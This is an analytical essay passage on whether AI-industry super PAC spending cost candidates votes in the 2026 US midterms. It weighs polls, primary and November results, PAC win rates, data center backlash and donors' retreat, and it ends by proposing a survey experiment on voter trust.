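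Common Dreams' *Voters in Key States See AI Campaign Cash as More Politically Toxic* (2026) reported on October 8 that voters in a survey considered AI money worse than money from AIPAC, the pro-Israel group. The article opened with a warning that candidates should seek the industry's support "at their own peril." But this ranking doesn't show how many votes candidates lose by taking either kind of money.

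Politico tested the question more directly in April 2026 with a poll by Public First, an independent firm that shares its name with the AI network. *Americans uneasy with AI, crypto even as they spend big on midterms* (2026), Viral Trends Report's repost of Politico's article, describes hypothetical contests between candidates with different backers. Respondents were much less likely to choose a candidate backed by a group that wanted looser AI rules than one backed by a group that wanted stricter rules for AI and technology companies.

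That result is bad news for Leading the Future, but it only partly supports Ocasio-Cortez. The matchups described what each group wanted, so they may have measured support for regulation more than dislike of the donors. They could also suggest that backing from a group like Public First, the AI network that wants stronger safeguards, would help a candidate. To test her prediction, a pollster would have to compare a candidate who has AI money with an otherwise identical candidate who has none.

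Polls about AIPAC's money come closer to that comparison. In October 2025 the Democratic firm Upswing Strategies surveyed 850 Democratic voters in congressional districts in Illinois, Michigan, Minnesota and Pennsylvania. According to Common Dreams, 48 percent agreed that they "could never support" a candidate funded by AIPAC or the pro-Israel lobby, and 28 percent felt strongly about it. But people can agree with a statement like that to express disapproval, without considering the candidate's opponent.

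A different group of voters, Jewish Democrats, gave a milder answer to a milder question in a survey reported by The Forward (2026). Forty percent said an AIPAC endorsement would make them less likely to support a candidate, 13 percent said more likely, and 47 percent said it would make no difference. The two polls aren't directly comparable, but in the second, people could at least say that it would make no difference. Some of those who said "less likely" would presumably have opposed the candidate anyway.

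Other polls are about policies that donors favor. Demand Progress commissioned an online poll of 2,257 likely voters in November 2025. In it, 61 percent of Democrats and 68 percent of independents said they would be less likely to support a Democratic member of Congress who voted to stop states from regulating AI. Indivisible (2026), a progressive group, found in August that more than seven in ten voters strongly favored limiting billionaires' influence over elections. Both organizations campaign on these issues. Their results give candidates a good reason to defend states' power to regulate AI and to support tighter campaign finance laws, but a candidate could do both and still keep AI money.

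### Why dislike may not change a vote

AI money can cost candidates votes only if voters care enough about AI to let it affect their choice. In June, Fortune (2026) reported that Blue Rose Research, a Democratic polling firm, had asked more than 6,000 people about 39 issues. AI had risen in importance more than any other issue, but it ranked 29th. Most people can disapprove of AI money and still vote based on other issues, such as the cost of groceries.

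Voters also have to know about the money. In Politico's poll, only 9 percent of Americans had heard of Leading the Future, compared with 48 percent for the National Rifle Association. Asked which groups were spending the most on the midterms, the largest share, 29 percent, wrongly named the oil and gas industry. Jim Renacci, a former Republican congressman from Ohio, told Politico that many voters don't hold the money against a candidate until they learn its source. The networks make the source harder to recognize by running ads on subjects unrelated to AI, like the ones praising Val Hoyle for standing up to drug companies.

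Party loyalty matters even more in a general election. A Democrat disgusted by AI investors' support for her candidate would usually have to vote Republican or stay home to act on it. In a primary she can easily choose another Democrat, so a backlash against AI money should hurt candidates mostly in primaries.

Some invented numbers show how these limits combine. Suppose 100,000 people vote in a two-candidate race, and 9 percent of one candidate's 55,000 supporters have heard of Leading the Future. If one in five of those 4,950 people learns about the group's help and switches sides, the candidate loses 990 votes to the opponent, and the candidate's lead falls from 10,000 votes to about 8,000. To make up for that loss, the group's ads would have to win over 990 of the opponent's supporters, a modest goal for a million dollars of advertising.

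These numbers depend partly on whether an opponent pays to tell voters about the money. If half the candidate's supporters knew of the group and switched at the same rate, the candidate would lose 5,500 votes and the race. Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, told Politico that Democrats' best approach was "to make their spending an issue."

### The primaries

Some of the first Democratic primaries in which Leading the Future spent heavily were in Illinois, where its results were mixed. The network spent more than $1.1 million to support Melissa Bean, a former representative and investment banker, in the 8th District. She beat Junaid Ahmed, whom Justice Democrats supported. In the 2nd District, it spent $1.4 million on Jesse Jackson Jr., who lost his bid to return to Congress after nearly 14 years away.

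Neither result is strong evidence of whether AI money cost candidates votes. Bean also had help from crypto and pro-Israel groups, which Common Dreams credits with giving her the edge. One of these, the AIPAC-aligned Elect Chicago Women, spent $9.8 million on two candidates, Bean and Laura Fine, according to Axios' *How AI, crypto and AIPAC are ending political careers* (2026). Any effect Leading the Future's ads had on the race can't be isolated. Jackson had pleaded guilty, after leaving Congress, to spending campaign money on himself, which would trouble voters whoever paid for his ads.

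Bean's victory shows that a poll response like "could never support" can be a poor guide to who wins. Nearly half of the Democrats in Upswing's survey used that phrase about AIPAC. Five months later, Bean won a Democratic primary in one of the surveyed states with help from AIPAC's allies. The poll may still have been accurate, because a candidate in a crowded primary can win with well under half the vote. But candidates should keep her win in mind when they read the October poll on AI money.

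By late June, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future had supported in primaries had won, two had not yet faced voters, and only Jackson had lost, according to a CNBC article reposted by the Office of Rep. Lieu. Public First Action had supported candidates in 11 races and lost only one, in New York, where Leading the Future opposed its candidate, Alex Bores.

In May, Axios' *OpenAI-linked PAC doubles down in Kentucky* (2026) found that Leading the Future had done better in Republican primaries than in Democratic ones. Voters' opinions of AI don't explain this well, because in Politico's poll 46 percent of Trump's voters and 49 percent of Harris's thought AI was developing too quickly. Democratic voters may be quicker to punish a candidate for having billionaires' support, or Leading the Future may have picked Republicans who were already more likely to win.

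Ritchie Torres is the best Democratic counterexample to the prediction. The network endorsed him, and he faced a progressive challenger, Michael Blake, in a Bronx primary where voters could reject him without helping a Republican. In *Election results*, White counts $2.8 million in super PAC support for Torres in that primary and $326,784 in direct contributions from the donors she tracks, with crypto money included in both figures. Torres won the primary and then the general election, so any votes he lost over the money were too few to defeat him.

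Opposing the industry didn't make candidates unelectable either. After the New York primary, Axios judged that candidates who wanted AI safety rules were "far from silenced." Both leading candidates in that race had supported the RAISE Act. By mid-July, Axios concluded that candidates were not clearly winning or losing on AI alone.

### The results in November

AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats over the whole election cycle, according to White's tracker, cited in *AI super PACs lost their biggest general election bet of the midterms* (Stan, 2026). That was about 2 percent of all outside spending on House and Senate races, which *The 2026 midterms, analyzed* (Semblen, 2026) puts at $3.69 billion using FEC filings.

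AI groups spent most of their money before the fall. Sledge found that the two main networks put $50.7 million into primaries, including $21.3 million for and against Bores. He traced 5 percent of direct spending to contested general election races, which would be roughly $4 million of the $79 million. AI groups spent about the same amount on one Senate candidate, Darline Graham of South Carolina.

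The industry spent more on Graham, a Republican, than on any other candidate in a competitive general election. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline." Stan reports that two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million to support Graham. A day earlier, White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, had counted nearly $4.1 million, including money for Graham's primary runoff. Late filings may explain the difference.

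White's headline figure of $250 million is a misleading measure of AI money, because about $170 million of it came from crypto. Her total for competitive races also combines the two industries, which spent $74.7 million on losing sides and $28.3 million on winning ones. Crypto groups spent more than $64 million in Ohio alone, where they failed to stop Sherrod Brown from returning to the Senate.

Her descriptions of individual races make it possible to separate AI money from crypto money. The table leaves out the crypto money and covers the races that she considered competitive and that had a winner by November 4.

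| Race | AI groups' spending | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | $4.1 million for Darline Graham (R) | Annie Andrews (D) |
| Michigan Senate | Just over $1 million for Mike Rogers (R) | Abdul El-Sayed (D) |
| Alabama, 2nd District | $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R), in the primary | Shomari Figures (D) |
| Maine Senate | $810,000 for Susan Collins (R) | Troy Jackson (D) |
| Iowa Senate | $171,000 for Ashley Hinson (R) | Josh Turek (D) |
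| Kansas Senate | $81,000 for Roger Marshall (R) | Adam Hamilton (D) |
| North Carolina, 1st District | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R), in the primary; $612,000 against her in the general election | Don Davis (D) |
| Colorado, 8th District | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Manny Rutinel (D) |
| Nebraska Senate | $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (R), in the primary | Pete Ricketts (R) |

AI groups spent about $7.6 million on the losing sides in these races and $1.5 million on the winning sides. More than half of the $7.6 million went to Graham. Without her race, the totals are about $3.5 million and $1.5 million, which is still a poor result but much less dramatic than White's combined total.

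These groups had different agendas. Public First paid to support Marques and Ricketts and to oppose Evans. The Guardrails Alliance, which wants stronger rules, paid for the ads against Buckhout. Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative group, supported the losing Republicans in Michigan, Maine and Iowa. In Kansas, its ad promoted AI and warned that politicians like Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders would try to regulate it "for their benefit," and the Democrat took the seat.

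Two other tallies suggest the same conclusion. According to Stan, Fortune found that in the closest races, most of the Republicans supported by either side's AI money lost. WIRED reported that Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and concluded that the network had little effect on the midterms.

### What a win rate hides

A super PAC can have a high win rate and almost no influence on who wins. The clearest example is Fairshake, the crypto network, whose spokesman told a newsletter after the election that it had backed winners in 86 of 93 races, or 92 percent.

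White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, divided the races by how likely Fairshake's candidate was to win. Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favorite, and 10 of the 18 competitive races (56 percent). Her two groups add up to 84 wins in 92 races, slightly fewer than Fairshake claims. If each of the 18 competitive races had been a coin toss, Fairshake would have had about a 40 percent chance of winning at least 10 without affecting any of them.

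Fairshake's overall win rate depends on the easy races. Giving token sums to another 74 sure winners would have raised it from 91 to 95 percent without changing who won. Fairshake's record looks worse when measured in dollars, because it spent most heavily where the result was uncertain. About half of its $154.5 million backed candidates who lost.

Leading the Future's win rate should also be judged by how competitive its races were. It won 25 of its 26 primaries decided by late June, or 96 percent, but those included Hoyle's, which she won by 58 points. The table lists five of its races that were in doubt in the primary or in November. The list is incomplete but includes its most expensive competitive races.

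| Candidate | Leading the Future's spending | Did the network get the result it wanted? |
|---|---|---|
| Alex Bores, New York | $8.1 million against | Yes, he lost the primary |
| Darline Graham, South Carolina | $4.8 million for | No, she won her runoff but lost in November |
| Jesse Jackson Jr., Illinois | $1.4 million for | No, he lost the primary |
| Melissa Bean, Illinois | $1.1 million for | Yes, she won the primary |
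| Laurie Buckhout, North Carolina | $0.5 million for | No, she won the primary but lost in November |

The network got the result it wanted in two of the five races. Those two races received 58 percent of the $15.9 million, but almost all of that went to the campaign against Bores, and the winner there, Micah Lasher, also wants to regulate AI. Excluding that race, only 14 percent of the remaining money went to a race with the result the network wanted. Five races are far too few to prove that the network's support hurts candidates, but they show that the 96 percent mostly reflects backing candidates who were already favored to win.

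Spending on safe seats can still be worthwhile by the network's own standard. Its leaders say they want allies who will pass a national AI framework, and a representative from a safe district has the same vote as one from a swing district. White thinks such spending also buys or rewards loyalty. On that view, the network did decently in the primaries but badly in November, when many potential Republican allies lost their seats.

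### Other reasons these candidates lost

The Democratic wave alone is enough to explain most of the November results. White listed twelve competitive races that had a winner by November 4, including the three in which only crypto groups had spent. Republicans lost eleven of them. Any donor who mainly backed Republicans in close races that year was going to lose, regardless of where the money came from.

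In White's account, Jon Husted in Ohio, Ken Paxton in Texas and Bryan Steil in Wisconsin had support from crypto groups but not AI groups, and they lost too. AI groups spent only $81,000 on Roger Marshall's Senate race in Kansas. Few voters can have seen the ads this money bought, and fewer still can have known who paid for them, so the money is very unlikely to have cost him his seat.

Public First's results also fit this explanation. After the election it called the losses "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts," but the Republican it backed in Alabama had lost too, in a district redrawn to favor his party. It got the result it wanted in Colorado, where it opposed a Republican. If voters had been punishing candidates for the policies of their AI donors, the Republicans Public First backed should have done better than those Leading the Future backed. The races in the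 table don't show that pattern, but there are too few of them to rule it out.

Anger over data centers is harder to separate from anger over AI money. On the same day, voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to Stan. An earlier Heatmap News poll found that Americans opposed data centers by 71 to 21 percent. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) concluded that this opposition helped shape key races. A politician who supported an unpopular data center could have lost votes without receiving any money from the industry.

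In South Carolina, the two problems probably made each other worse. "Data Center Darline" is an attack on what Graham would allow to be built, but $4.8 million from AI investors made it easier to believe. She was also running for the Senate in a state that normally elects Republicans easily, so her loss needs more explanation than Husted's in Ohio. She may also have been a weak candidate, since she had needed a runoff to win the nomination. Her loss is the best single piece of evidence that AI money costs candidates votes, but one race can't separate the effect of the donors from the effects of the data centers, the candidate and the year.

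Democratic campaigns believed the subject would help them. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) found ads about holding technology companies accountable in 136 federal and gubernatorial races, compared with two ads mentioning Big Tech from 2020 to 2024. By some estimates, the campaigns spent $60 million on them. Tech Oversight, which wants such ads to succeed, argues that campaigns test their messages before spending that much. That is a fair point, and it makes the ads better evidence than a poll, where respondents risk nothing by answering.

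But the most common themes in these ads were the cost of living, data centers and favors for technology companies in Washington. Only a minority were about candidates' donors, including one that attacked Buckhout for her support from an AI super PAC. She lost to Davis, an incumbent, in a strongly Democratic year, so the attack may have helped him or made no difference. *In the first "AI election," Democrats launch an ad blitz* (Curi, 2026) reports that Democrats also bought $4 million of ads in the final week to test whether anxiety about AI would turn voters against Republican incumbents in four swing districts.

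A better test than counting wins and losses would compare AI-backed Republicans with Republicans in similar districts who had no AI money, and ask whether the first group lost more support since the previous election. It would have to account for data center disputes in each district and for how much the opponent advertised about the donors. Even a careful study might find no effect, because AI groups spent so little in the districts where a difference would be easiest to see.

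### The donors pull back

Before the election, some of the industry's leaders came to doubt the spending. In June, Greg Brockman told OpenAI's staff that he planned no more gifts to Leading the Future. Stan reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Later that month, Landymore (2026) wrote in *AI Billionaires Are Flooding Money Into Politics to Influence Elections* that the donors were not getting the political capital they had hoped for.

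Leading the Future also held back money. It had about $31 million in July, spent about $10 million on the general election, and finished with just over $20 million. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen told Sledge that the companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout." Sledge takes the groups' avoidance of close races as a sign that they had learned how unpopular they were.

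He may be right. A network with $20 million left over could have entered more of the races that decided control of Congress, and its leaders presumably had private polls showing how voters would react. But there are more ordinary explanations. Republicans were heading for heavy losses, so many of their close races were bad investments, and Leading the Future would have angered Democrats it needed if it had tried to defeat their colleagues. It may also be saving money for 2028.

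Altman's remark supports a weaker claim than Ocasio-Cortez's. Money that isn't working has won too few votes or allies to justify its cost, which hurts the donor but not the candidate, whereas toxic money leaves the candidate worse off. The donations were also causing trouble among OpenAI's employees, which gave Brockman a reason to stop that had nothing to do with voters.

The retreat was also one-sided, because groups that favor AI safety became a major source of campaign money while Leading the Future's donations dried up. Public First's Brad Carson had planned to enter 50 to 60 races by the end of the midterms. If some donors concluded that voters would punish any candidate with AI money, pro-safety donors evidently disagreed.

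### Authority and trust

Ocasio-Cortez also predicted that Democrats who took AI money would "lose authority and trust." Colin McGlynn, an AI policy adviser at Demand Progress, made the same point to *The American Prospect* in June about Democrats like Torres, who support some regulation. He said they have "lost credibility" if they take money from people who want no regulation. His argument is plausible, but he had no measurements to support it.

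Election results can't settle this either. A representative in a safe seat can lose her constituents' trust and still win easily, because they trust the other party less. The lost trust might hurt her later, when she asks them to accept a compromise on preemption and they suspect she is repaying a donor. In Politico's poll, 41 percent of Americans said special interest groups have too much influence, so some voters may distrust her before they learn anything about her donors.

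Politico's matchups come closest to measuring the damage, but they measured which candidate people would choose, and people can choose a candidate they don't trust. A survey experiment could test the prediction fairly cheaply. Researchers would describe the same Democrat and the same AI bill to everyone, then tell one randomly chosen group that AI executives had donated to her and another that she had refused their money. They would then ask everyone whether she was acting in the public's interest. A third group, told that the donations came from Anthropic's executives, would show whether people make an exception for a company that asks for regulation.
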